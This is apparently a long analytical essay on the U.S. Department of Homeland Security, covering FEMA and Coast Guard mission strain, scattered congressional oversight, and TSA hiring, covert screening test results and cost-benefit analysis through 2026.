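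The staffing problem has since got worse. FEMA lost 22 percent of its employees between January 2025 and June 2026, leaving 20,300, and GAO warned in August that staffing could become "critically low" (Frank 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). The losses came from firings, buyouts and a government-wide hiring freeze. Mission conflict may have added to the strain. House Democrats alleged in July that the administration had diverted relief workers to immigration enforcement (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Under Fire for Diverting Disaster Relief Workers to Immigration Policing*). If the allegation is true, it is a clearer case of the department's priorities displacing FEMA's than most of the evidence from 2005.

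Congress is again considering making FEMA independent. A bill from the leaders of the House transportation committee would take it out of the department (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). The committee approved the bill in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). President Trump, who at first talked of getting rid of FEMA, appointed a review council, which in May 2026 recommended paying aid faster but limiting it to the most damaging disasters.

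Cameron Hamilton, who now runs FEMA, was its acting head in 2025. The administration fired him the day after he told a House hearing that abolishing the agency would not be in the public's interest, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026). The Senate confirmed him as administrator in August 2026. He told another House panel on November 19 that FEMA needed immediate and lasting reform, but gave no details (News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026)).

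Independence would restore FEMA's direct access to the president, but that is not always an advantage. The president decides whether to grant disaster aid whether or not FEMA is independent, and Frank reports that in July 2026 Trump denied it to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements.

### The Coast Guard's hours and money

The Coast Guard guards ports and intercepts smugglers, but it also rescues sailors, inspects ships, enforces fishing laws and cleans up oil spills. In the two years before the attacks, work outside homeland security took up an average of 62 percent of the hours its boats, cutters and aircraft spent on missions.

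*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports the sharpest declines. Coast Guard hours spent protecting fish and other marine life fell by a third, hours on marine safety by 43 percent, and hours protecting the marine environment by 64 percent. Annual spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

Cuéllar also repeats a newspaper's figure that hours spent on security had risen by 1,200 percent by 2005. That cannot be right for all security work. If security already took 38 percent of the Coast Guard's hours, such a rise would bring security hours alone to almost five times its previous total for all work. The figure may refer only to port security, which probably started from a low base.

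The falls in hours are more believable, but the merger can hardly have caused them. The figures compare the year from April 2002 to March 2003 with the period before, and the Coast Guard joined the department only at the end of that year. The attacks had already given it new duties, such as escorting ships into port. The FBI also moved hundreds of agents from other crimes to counterterrorism, even though it stayed in the Justice Department throughout.

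The merger may have made a temporary shift permanent. By Cuéllar's count, the Coast Guard issued an average of 3.8 safety and environmental rules a year in the last six Clinton years, 2.6 in the first two Bush years, and about 2 after the transfer. Most of that decline again came before the transfer. But the Coast Guard had been issuing about one rule a year with large economic effects, and it issued none in its first four years in the department. It postponed a major rule on oil spills, citing its counterterrorism workload.

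The Coast Guard showed some signs of recovery. The department's inspector general reported that the hours spent on some older missions had risen slightly by 2005, and the Coast Guard said it was meeting some of its targets. One target was the share of fishermen who obeyed the rules, which it measured only on boats it boarded. That share can rise even if the Coast Guard boards fewer boats and more of those it doesn't board break the law.

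During Hurricane Katrina, the Coast Guard rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, even though it belonged to the same department as FEMA. Rescue was one of its duties before the merger, so the merger did not ruin all of its older work. Congress had moved the Coast Guard into the department as an intact service whose commandant reported directly to the secretary, while FEMA had no such protection until 2006. That difference probably helped, but the Coast Guard also had its own boats and helicopters and a task that was easier to define.

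### Did the White House want this?

In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Cohen and her co-authors, Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, argue that the damage to legacy mandates was part of the merger's appeal to the White House. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Bush first opposed a department, then changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress.
2. He then proposed one much larger than any existing plan, including many units with little connection to security. The White House was even willing to consider adding the regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation.
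3. He promised that the merger would need no new money.
4. The agencies therefore had to take staff and hours for their new security duties from their older work.
5. This served the administration's domestic aims, because it weakened regulation without an open attack on it.

The last step assumes that politicians avoid blame by weakening regulation in ways voters don't notice. Cuéllar contrasts this with the Reagan administration, which attacked regulation openly. Courts blocked its attempt to drop a car safety rule, and the head of its environmental agency resigned under pressure. Voters are much less likely to notice if the Coast Guard inspects fewer ships because it is guarding a harbour.

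The size of the proposal, the promise of no new money, and the warnings are all on record. Some of Bush's own aides pointed out security risks in so large a merger, and many legislators and employees understood the threat to older duties. The authors infer the White House's motive, saying that its choices "make little sense" unless it wanted to affect those duties, but they leave open how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned this.

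Those choices make sense under other assumptions. The plan's drafters worked in haste and may have added agencies without considering the cost. Bush was also competing with a bill from Senate Democrats, and a bigger plan let him take back the initiative. The promise of no new money may have reflected a sincere, if optimistic, belief that merging agencies would save enough to cover its own cost.

In February 2001, a national security commission led by former senators from both parties had already proposed an agency containing FEMA, the Coast Guard, Customs and the Border Patrol. The commission wanted to build on FEMA's strengths, and its proposal suggests that there were reasons to put the Coast Guard there other than weakening environmental rules. Bush's wish to give FEMA the terrorism preparedness work also fits badly with a plan to deprive it of resources, although that work was itself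 about security.

Cuéllar's best reply is that the White House left much of the authority over customs revenue at the Treasury and much of the animal and plant health service at the Agriculture Department, but moved the Coast Guard with all its environmental powers. The administration may have wanted those powers to weaken, but it is at least as likely that nobody wanted to divide a service whose crews use the same ships for everything. *Running Aground* is not independent evidence that could settle the question, because Cuéllar wrote it the year after the joint article and drew heavily on that article.

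Under either explanation, an agency with new duties and too little new money has to neglect something. Cuéllar opposed undoing the merger because he thought that would only add to the disruption. He proposed an office of career officials inside the department to defend its environmental and safety work, like the offices it already had for privacy and drug enforcement. He also wanted Congress to hold hearings on the neglected duties, though oversight of the department was still scattered among congressional committees.

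## Congressional oversight of the department

Congress merged the agencies in 2002 but left most of the committees that supervised them unchanged, so the new secretary answered to dozens of committees and subcommittees. Critics have blamed this arrangement for wasted time, blocked legislation and weak oversight of the department, though some of these criticisms are better supported than others.

### How committees hold jurisdiction

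Two kinds of committee supervise a typical agency. An authorising committee writes the laws that define the agency's duties, and an appropriations committee decides how much money it gets. Each chamber's rules divide subjects among its committees, and moving an agency to another department does not change those rules. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Homeland Security Act addressed committee structure only with a statement that each chamber should review it.

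When the written rules would let a bill go to several committees, the chamber's parliamentarian chooses where to send it, and the choice becomes a precedent for later bills. Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021) explains that changes to the rules often just confirm such precedents. A committee that had handled Coast Guard bills for decades therefore had a strong claim to the next one, whichever department the Coast Guard belonged to.

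The committees defended these claims while the department was still a bill. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) recounts that nine House committees held sessions to propose changes to the bill. All seven authors had worked for the House Homeland Security Committee, which stood to gain from consolidation. The transportation committee voted to keep the Coast Guard and FEMA out of the department, but lost. The Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes and trade, protected its own authority by adding a provision that left customs revenue with the Treasury. This weakens Cuéllar's argument about the White House's motives, because he treated the split in customs work as the administration's choice.

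Congress had done better in 1946, when it merged the army and navy committees in each chamber a year before creating the Department of Defense. CSIS-BENS Task Force's *Untangling the Web* (2004), a paper from a think tank and a business group, cites this as a model. But that reform joined only two committees in each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the House has usually left its committees unchanged after executive branch reorganisations.

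### The 9/11 Commission's recommendation

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, made 41 recommendations in July 2004. One was that Congress create "a single, principal point of oversight and review for homeland security". The commission wanted one permanent committee in each chamber to have authority over the whole department.

The Senate responded that October, when a working group proposed giving the Governmental Affairs Committee oversight of the department, except for the Coast Guard and airport security. Other committees took back more on the Senate floor. The final resolution added "Homeland Security" to the committee's name but withheld oversight of areas including the Coast Guard, airport security, the Secret Service and most immigration work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary* (2004) of the resolution.

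Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, called the result a shell. In speeches reproduced in Vote Smart's *Intelligence Committee Reorganization* (2004), he calculated that only about 5,700 of the department's 175,000 employees worked in units clearly under the committee. That exaggerates the loss, because the units he listed as removed had only about 122,000 employees. Many of the other nearly 50,000 were presumably customs and border staff whom the committee would partly oversee. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wanted the Judiciary Committee to keep oversight of the Secret Service, objected that the Senate had held no hearings on the plan and was rushing it through before a recess.

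In January 2005 the House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent and gave it authority over "overall homeland security policy". But the chairman of the Rules Committee, David Dreier, assured the other committees that they would keep bills on their own subjects. O'Hara and colleagues found that over the next decade the new committee received one bill under that authority. The committee also got authority over port security, but the transportation committee kept the Coast Guard, which does much of the work of guarding ports.

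Each chamber created a single appropriations subcommittee for the department, consolidating control over most of its money but not over the laws governing its work. The CSIS-BENS Task Force thought the subcommittees worked well, since the department's first two spending bills passed without unusual trouble.

### Counting the committees

Totals from 70 to 119 circulate, and they measure different things:

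- The CSIS-BENS Task Force searched a database of testimony and the committees' websites. It counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some responsibility for homeland security before the merger and 79 in 2003 and 2004.
- Light, in *The Homeland Security Hash*, written about four years after the department opened, reported that officials had to testify before 70 congressional units in the previous year. This leaves out any that asked only for briefings.
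- The department's own legislative office counted 119 for 2011 and 2012. An advertisement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) breaks this down into 92 committees and subcommittees and 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups.
- A figure of 108 also circulated in 2012. It appears, for example, in the title of an appendix to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012).
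- Good Authority put the number at more than 90 in October 2021.

Reformers have used these figures to argue that the problem kept growing. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported counts of 86 in 2003, 108 in 2012 and then 119, but the last figure includes the caucuses, which have no power over legislation. The Annenberg advertisement describes a rise from 88 in 2004 to 92, although 88 was the CSIS-BENS count for the period before the department existed. Without the caucuses, the counts for the department run from 79 to 92, and even that rise may not be real because the counters used different methods.

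The totals also count each body equally. The department's chart for 2011 and 2012 shows that the two homeland security committees and the two appropriations committees, with their subcommittees, accounted for about 71 percent of its contacts with Congress. The House Agriculture Committee accounted for 0.4 percent of the House contacts, which amounts to six or seven meetings in two years. The CSIS-BENS Task Force estimated in 2004 that six committees and subcommittees did at least 80 percent of the oversight of the Defense Department, which had 36 overseers. Homeland Security's oversight was more scattered, but the totals overstate the difference. But a committee that rarely meets with officials can still hold up a bill.

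### Hearings, briefings and staff time

The fullest figures on workload come from Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013). The task force included both leaders of the 9/11 Commission, former department officials and members of Congress. In 2011 and 2012, the department sent more than 400 witnesses to 289 hearings and took part in over 4,300 briefings and other meetings. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar budget, but in 2007 and 2008 it testified at half as many hearings as Homeland Security and gave less than a tenth as many briefings.

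Chertoff said that the department attended 370 hearings and gave more than 5,000 briefings in 2007 and 2008. By that count, the number of hearings fell by about a fifth over the next four years.

The department spent the equivalent of 66 years of staff time answering Congress in 2009, at a cost of $10 million. For a department of roughly 200,000 people, that is about one employee in 3,000. Senior officials' time matters more, because few people can testify for the department and each hearing took about a month of staff work to prepare. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, said that four secretaries, two from each party, had called Congress their most important problem in fighting terrorism (The Daily Signal's *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (2014)). Their agreement is notable, even though officials usually want less supervision.

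Some of the oversight effort went into disputes over which committees had jurisdiction. In November 2012 John Pistole, the head of the Transportation Security Administration, refused to appear before the House aviation subcommittee because it had no jurisdiction over his agency. The office of the department's inspector general accepted an invitation to the same hearing.

### Did scattered oversight do harm?

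The clearest evidence comes from a bill on biological and other unconventional weapons. It would have required a joint plan from the intelligence and security agencies and restored a White House post for biodefence. The House sent it to the Homeland Security Committee and five others. According to O'Hara and colleagues, only the Homeland Security Committee worked on it, and it died after eight months when that Congress ended in 2012. The other five may have disliked the bill, but they did not have to vote against it to block it.

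Former senator Bob Graham gave the 2013 task force a similar example. The government kept a list of 75 biological threats, although experts thought only a dozen or so deserved close attention. He said a bill to set priorities failed largely because one committee oversaw Homeland Security, another oversaw the health department, and each wanted the department it oversaw to manage the list.

Cybersecurity is a weaker case. Four House committees produced rival bills in 2012, none of which passed both chambers, and President Obama issued an executive order the next year instead. But people also disagreed about whether Homeland Security or the National Security Agency should lead, and a single committee would have had to settle that too. Scattered jurisdiction probably delayed cybersecurity legislation, but Congress passed at least three such laws in 2014 with the same committees in place.

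Thad Allen, by then a former head of the Coast Guard, told the task force that the number of committees made it very hard to regulate small boats that terrorists might use. He added that there had been no "appetite" for regulating them. Boat owners would presumably have objected to licences and tracking devices even if only one committee had overseen the department.

Congress passes an authorisation act for the Defense Department every year, which lets it set priorities and update the law. As of 2015 it had never passed a comprehensive one for Homeland Security. A bill for 2008 lost important provisions to satisfy the chairmen of other committees, and another committee held up the bill for 2012. Congress passed no authorisation act for the Coast Guard during Allen's four years in charge, so he had no means of changing the law on oil spills or vessel safety.

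Other agencies also spent money without current authorisation. Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute estimate the total at about $400 billion a year across the federal government. They argue that the problem is worse for a new department, which is plausible because its agencies arrived with old laws written for other departments.

Chertoff complained that committees gave the department inconsistent directions, which it could then ignore. The task force report that quotes him gives no example of conflicting directions, so the claim relies mainly on his word. A study by the political scientists Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jen Selin offers some indirect support, finding that Congress had less influence over an agency, relative to the president, when more committees oversaw it. But agencies overseen by many committees also tend to have many missions, which may itself make them harder for Congress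 to direct.

The old committees may also have slowed the merger. Williams (2008) found in *Strengthening Homeland Security* that the main agencies still set their own agendas five years after the merger, often with strong support from allies in Congress. A secretary who wanted to shift money or staff between agencies had to expect resistance from the committees that had always protected those agencies.

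There is good evidence that scattered oversight slowed ordinary legislation, especially on subjects Homeland Security shared with another department. None of this evidence shows that scattered oversight let an attack succeed.

### The case for several overseers

In 2004, Representative Henry Waxman opposed a single House committee, arguing that it would become "quite comfortable with the bureaucracy" and that several committees would examine the department from different perspectives. His worry resembles capture, in which a committee protects the department it is supposed to check. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, later said that Congress had intended a "purposeful redundancy". James Oberstar, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, thought a new committee would need years to match the expertise of the existing ones.

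Several committees oversaw the department, but Good Authority describes gaps where no committee knows that a problem is its job. In 2020 the department's intelligence office circulated reports about journalists to law enforcement officers sent to Portland, Oregon, and Congress did little about it. The number of hearings is also a poor measure of scrutiny. The Lugar Center's *House Committee on Homeland Security* rates the committee as one of the House's more active investigators, but credits it with no more than seven investigative hearings in each two-year Congress from 2013 to 2016.

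Defenders also say that the old committees protect legacy mandates. The Coast Guard is a fair test because the transportation committee kept jurisdiction over it. The Coast Guard's hours on environmental protection and marine safety still fell sharply after 2001, though the committee may have prevented a worse decline.

Congress's response to Hurricane Katrina is better evidence for the defenders of scattered jurisdiction. Congress passed the 2006 reform of FEMA little more than a year after the storm, even though several committees had a stake in it. Scattered jurisdiction apparently matters less when the public is paying attention.

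Investigating a department and blocking its bills are separate powers, and the case for several overseers applies mainly to investigation. One of the 2013 task force's proposals would have separated the two by setting a time limit for any secondary committee that receives a bill, after which the bill would return to the main committee. Secondary committees could still have questioned officials but could no longer have killed a bill by ignoring it.

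### Reform since 2013 and the next Congress

The task force also asked for one main committee in each chamber, with some members who also sat on the other committees involved. Three former secretaries endorsed consolidation in 2014. Sunnylands reported that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, then made an authorisation act a priority for the Congress that met in 2015. House committees have since tried to coordinate through agreements in 2017 and 2021. In 2021, Good Authority still described consolidation as the only major recommendation of the 9/11 Commission that nobody had carried out.

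The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will probably examine the department more aggressively. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which gives them the power to compel testimony. Bennie Thompson, who is running to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, plans to investigate the department's spending, alleged corruption, and every death in its custody or during its arrests (Gibson, *Dems put Noem on notice*, 2026). Party leaders in both chambers also want to examine the billions spent on immigration detention, shootings by immigration agents, and the purchase of private jets under Kristi Noem, whom Trump fired as secretary in March. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) also lists staffing cuts at the department's cybersecurity agency as a subject of investigation.

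The department's general counsel dismissed the Democrats' plans as "political shenanigans" and said the department was well prepared for them. According to Terpstra (2026), in *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?*, subpoenas are the Democrats' strongest tool, but the department's funding and the White House limit what they can achieve. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee have drawn up their own list of people who should "lawyer up", so at least two House committees may soon question the same officials.

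The 2013 task force thought the start of a new Congress was the best time to redraw committee jurisdictions. Neither Thompson's priorities nor the leaders' list, as Gibson reports them, includes this change.

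## The Transportation Security Administration and airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was barely a year old and already ran the country's airport checkpoints when it joined the Department of Homeland Security, while most of the other agencies that joined were decades old. Congress had told TSA to build a national workforce from almost nothing, so its record is evidence about creating new capacity quickly, whereas the rest of the merger mostly reorganized existing capacity. TSA hired its screeners on time, but undercover test results leaked in 2015 and 2017 suggested that they missed most of the mock weapons and bombs.

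### Hiring a workforce in a year

Before the September 11 attacks, airlines paid contractors to screen passengers. *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) quotes aviation security expert Jeff Price, who says airlines paid screeners as little as they could get away with. Price puts more of the blame for the attacks on weak federal standards, which then let passengers carry small knives on board.

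President Bush signed the law creating TSA on November 19, 2001. It gave the agency one year to put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports, which numbered 429 according to Book's *Quest*. Five airports kept contractors as part of a pilot program. TSA took on and trained over 55,000 people by the end of 2002, after sifting through more than 1.7 million applications, according to Nextgov's *TSA* (2004). The agency came close to meeting a second target, checking every suitcase for explosives by the end of that year. *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003) put the share checked at about 90 percent.

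Recruiting cost far more than planned. In March 2002 TSA gave NCS Pearson, a testing company, a contract worth about $104 million to help find and assess applicants. Nine months later the price had reached $741 million, or roughly $13,500 for each person hired.

Pearson had planned to interview applicants at its own assessment centres. TSA switched to hotels and resorts, and officials later said Pearson's centres had not attracted enough candidates. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* notes that internal documents obtained by the Washington Post conflicted with the official accounts. Each site needed plenty of space and fast data lines, and had to be free for weeks and within two hours' drive of the airports that were hiring. Few places in the Colorado mountains qualified, so TSA used a resort in Telluride, at a cost of $39,727 per recruit, according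 to Fox News' *TSA recruiting marked by uncontrolled spending*. More applicants than expected also failed the assessments.

Pearson billed a total of $885 million. Federal contract auditors identified $298 million of deficient expenses, but Pearson and TSA had kept such poor records that the auditors could not give an opinion on the total. DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment Program* (2005) reports that Pearson and TSA then settled at the contract's ceiling price. Pearson's president, Mac Curtis, said in Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003) that "there was no blueprint for this" and that the deadlines were "immovable". This was a fair defence, but it does not cover the claims that Pearson had charged the wrong rates for subcontractors' labour, which Pearson later paid to settle, as the Department of Justice announced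 in 2008.

The deadline probably explains much of the waste, but TSA also had trouble when it had more time. In 2016 it gave Accenture a recruitment contract worth up to $290 million, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021) found fault with TSA's supervision of that contract too.

Training and supervision took longer than hiring. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2003) said that TSA had made an "impressive start" on building a results-oriented culture while concentrating on its deadlines. By September 2003, according to Government Executive's *TSA screeners lack training, supervision* (2003), GAO had found that TSA still had no recurrent training programme for screeners and collected little information on how well they detected weapons. TSA had met its hiring target, which Congress could easily check,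 almost a year earlier, but it still could not tell whether its screeners were doing their jobs well.

### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had gotten past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The article, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), drew these details from officials briefed on a classified report.

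Seventy is a small number of tests, but if they were a fair sample, the true detection rate would still be low, between about 1 and 12 percent.

It is harder to judge whether the 2015 tests were a fair sample. John Roth, the department's inspector general, testified that his office used ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training" (Roth (2015), in *TSA*). Auditors who work for the department may still know more about checkpoints than most passengers, but these were not an elite team. TSA's defenders have often said that covert testers are unrealistically good. John Pistole, then the agency's head, told Congress in 2013 that testers knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. ABC's story repeats that remark, but Pistole made it before the 2015 tests, and it doesn't fit them.

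Roth's auditors ran the tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results. They tested the checkpoint as a whole, so the number of misses does not measure the screeners alone. Roth said that machines, procedures and people had all failed. The public doesn't know which items the auditors carried or how they hid them, so it can't tell whether the checkpoints missed, for example, a folding knife in a bag or explosives under clothing.

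The department responded with retraining, changed procedures and a new academy for screeners. The retraining and reforms also lengthened the queues in early 2016, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*.

In a second leak, in November 2017, a source familiar with a new classified report told ABC that checkpoints had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the figure was 80 percent, the source said, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The same source called this an improvement on 2015. That may well be true, but without knowing the number of tests or the items used, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better screening rather than a different mix of tests.

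### How TSA tested itself

TSA also runs its own covert tests, which for years overstated how well screeners performed. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor tested them than when local TSA staff did, and TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had been too high. Zenko, a specialist in this kind of testing, thinks screeners often recognised the testers. Smaller airports had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know, and some borrowed FBI agents or National Guard members. Headquarters also did not require airports to act on the results.

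TSA redesigned its testing programme in 2016 and began sending outside teams to repeat some of the tests that local staff ran, so that it could compare the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 of these tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the local and outside results agreed well enough. At checkpoints, the outside teams got more items through in every six-month period, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data.

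GAO's staff saw some of the reasons when they watched the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint in view of the screeners. At another, a screener said that screeners often knew when they were being tested because local officials used the same bag every time. Meanwhile, TSA was sending the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of its own performance.

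A separate TSA office ran more rigorous tests, including 280 attempts to get one type of bomb through larger airports in carry-on bags. The office chose airports at random and had statisticians plan the work. But TSA was slow to act on the results. Since 2015 the office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process TSA set up to fix them, and as of September 2018 none had been formally resolved. For some of them, TSA took up to seven months to decide which part of the agency should deal with the problem. GAO made nine recommendations, and TSA accepted them all.

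Detection rates remain classified, so outsiders still rely mostly on the two leaks. Seventeen years after its creation, TSA had learned how to test itself properly but not how to fix the problems it found. That is worrying for anyone who hopes that an agency built in haste will improve with practice.

### How many attacks would screening have to prevent?

A checkpoint that misses most mock bombs could still be worth its cost if attacks are damaging enough. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have spent years applying ordinary risk analysis to this question. In their method, the yearly benefit of a security measure is the number of successful attacks expected each year without it, multiplied by the loss from each attack and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives a break-even rate:

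*attacks per year needed to break even = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)*

The following rough version uses current figures. *Senate confirms Trump pick to oversee TSA* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 President Trump proposed cutting TSA's budget by just over $1.5 billion, or about 20 percent, which implies a budget of about $7.5 billion. The losses are illustrative, ranging from that of one destroyed airliner with 300 people aboard to a figure close to Mueller and Stewart's estimate for September 11.

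| Loss per attack | Break-even rate if TSA removes 10% of the risk | Break-even rate if TSA removes 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 15 attacks a year | 3 attacks a year |
| $50 billion | 1.5 attacks a year | 1 attack every 3.3 years |
| $200 billion | 1 attack every 2.7 years | 1 attack every 13 years |

These rates look high for a country that has suffered one attack on the scale of September 11. They also leave out passengers' time. In 2015 TSA screened about 1.8 million passengers a day. If screening takes each of them ten minutes, and an hour is worth $40, their time adds about $4.4 billion a year to the cost and raises every rate in the table by nearly 60 percent.

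But the budget pays for more than checkpoints, and nobody proposes to let passengers board unsearched. It would be fairer to compare the TSA with the cheaper screening that airlines ran before 2001, perhaps under stricter rules. The TSA's added cost and benefit would then both be smaller, and there is no good estimate of either.

The result depends mostly on deterrence, because the attack rate in the formula is the rate there would be without TSA. Suppose terrorists try to attack an American flight once a decade, screeners stop a fifth of them, and a successful attack costs $50 billion. If the checkpoints deter nobody, TSA prevents one attack every fifty years, for a benefit of $1 billion a year. If they deter nine out of ten would-be attackers, there would have been one attack a year without them, and the benefit is about $46 billion a year. The record of attempts and the screeners' skill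 are the same in both cases, but TSA costs more than seven times its benefit in the first case and far less than its benefit in the second.

The known plots don't show which case is closer to the truth. Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, boarded in Paris, and the man who tried the same with a bomb in his underwear in 2009 boarded in Amsterdam. That could mean that American checkpoints deter attackers, or that there were few attackers in the United States.

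Mueller and Stewart lean towards the second explanation. Terrorists in America rarely attack trains, stadiums or checkpoint queues, though all are easy targets. If checkpoints were deterring many determined attackers, some should have turned to those targets, and any who did would reduce the benefit of keeping them off aircraft. This argument is strong against the $46 billion case but weaker against a milder one, since some terrorist groups do seem to want to attack airliners in particular.

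Even weak screening can also deter a plot that needs several people. If screeners catch one carrier in five, and each attempt is independent, a team of four has about a 59 percent chance of losing at least one member. At the 2015 detection rate, the chance is about 16 percent. This may be the best reason to care about the difference between the two leaked figures.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

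Some measures adopted after September 11 fare far better than others in a cost-benefit comparison. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, assumed that without the new measures an attack as deadly as September 11 would happen once a decade, killing about 300 people a year on average. They looked at two ways of stopping hijackers already on board.

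Hardened cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year. Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors removed about 17 percent of the risk, preventing 50 deaths a year at $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals, the armed officers who fly undercover, cost about $900 million a year. Because marshals were on at most about a tenth of flights, Stewart and Mueller estimated that marshals removed under 2 percent of the risk, preventing five deaths a year. That is $180 million per life saved, far more than the few million dollars that American regulators usually consider reasonable.

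The percentages are the study's own judgements, and the figure for marshals gives little weight to deterrence, even though a hijacker can't know which flights have a marshal aboard. But the gap is so wide that large errors wouldn't change the ranking. If marshals were ten times as effective as assumed, each life they saved would still cost over twenty times as much as one saved by a door. Roth also discussed the air marshals under the heading of questionable investments.

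Secure cockpit doors can also keep out people trying to stop a dangerous pilot, a risk the study could not have counted. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. The doors are still a cheap measure with a clear purpose, and they did not depend on a new agency, because the existing aviation regulator ordered airlines to fit them by April 2003.

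### Behaviour detection

TSA also trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The programme, called SPOT, employed more than 2,800 people and cost about $878 million from 2007 to 2012.

GAO reviewed SPOT in November 2013. Drawing on more than 400 studies, it found that people who try to detect lies from behaviour do about as well as chance, or slightly better, and concluded that SPOT's indicators might not identify dangerous passengers. Roth's office had audited the programme the same year and found that TSA could not show it was cost-effective or that officers chose passengers objectively. TSA later revised its list of indicators, but in 2017 GAO found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 revised indicators.

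The idea has some merit. Roth described two cases in which an alert official stopped a terrorist. A customs officer in Washington state thought Ahmed Ressam was acting "hinky" and had his car searched, which ended a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. An immigration officer turned away a man who would have been the twentieth hijacker on September 11, because he gave evasive answers. But both officers were questioning one traveller at a time, while SPOT officers mostly watched queues. If SPOT officers had wrongly picked out 1 percent of passengers, they would have had to check 18,000 innocent people every day, perhaps for years without encountering a terrorist.

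TSA expanded SPOT before it had good evidence that the method worked, much as it had deployed screeners before it could measure their skill. By 2013 the programme was six years old, so the emergency of 2001 does little to excuse the lack of good evidence.

### Travellers who drove instead

Airport screening may also increase road deaths if it leads people to drive instead of fly, because driving is much more dangerous.

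In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) compared passenger numbers at airports that had introduced a new security measure with those at airports that had not yet done so. Baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall and 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports. The switch from private to federal passenger screeners had little effect. From these figures, they calculated that baggage screening led to about 129 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

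If that continued for a year, the deaths would equal those from the loss of two large airliners. It probably did not, because queues shortened and passengers got used to the routine. The estimate of deaths is also much rougher than the estimate of lost traffic, because it depends on how many of the people who chose not to fly drove instead, and how far.

A 2009 paper by the same three economists estimated that as many as 2,300 people died because travellers drove instead of flying after September 11. That estimate covers the whole response to the attacks, including fear of flying, though people sometimes quote it as the death toll of airport security.

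### Private and federal screeners

Congress allowed airports to return to private contractors, and since 2004 they have been able to apply through the Screening Partnership Program. The private screeners follow TSA's procedures, take the same training as federal screeners and use equipment that TSA provides. About 20 airports take part, including San Francisco and Kansas City.

Roth's testers included some of these airports in 2015 and found no difference. In 2007 USA Today had obtained a classified TSA report that favoured the contractors. Screeners missed about 75 percent of mock bombs and bomb parts at Los Angeles and 60 percent at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20 percent at privately screened San Francisco. The gap is large, but it comes from only three airports. The inspector general had also found that in 2003 and 2004 TSA and contractor staff at San Francisco tracked undercover testers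 on cameras and warned the screeners. Contractors evidently have the same temptation as federal managers to spoil a test.

The evidence on cost is no clearer. TSA estimated in 2007 that private screening cost about 17 percent more than federal screening. GAO criticised the agency's method, and in 2011 TSA lowered its estimate to 3 percent.

This suggests that the employer matters less than the rules, the equipment and how honestly screeners are tested. If so, much of the improvement since 2001, whatever its size, came from stricter federal standards, which Congress could have imposed without making 55,000 people federal employees. But airports choose whether to join the programme, and those that do may be unusually well run.

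Private screening had one clear advantage in the spring of 2026. A government shutdown left 50,000 TSA workers without pay for six weeks, and waits at some airports reached four hours or more. Contractors kept paying their screeners, and the airports they staffed reportedly had shorter queues. But Dallas Fort Worth, which uses federal screeners, also avoided long waits.

### Privatisation in late 2026

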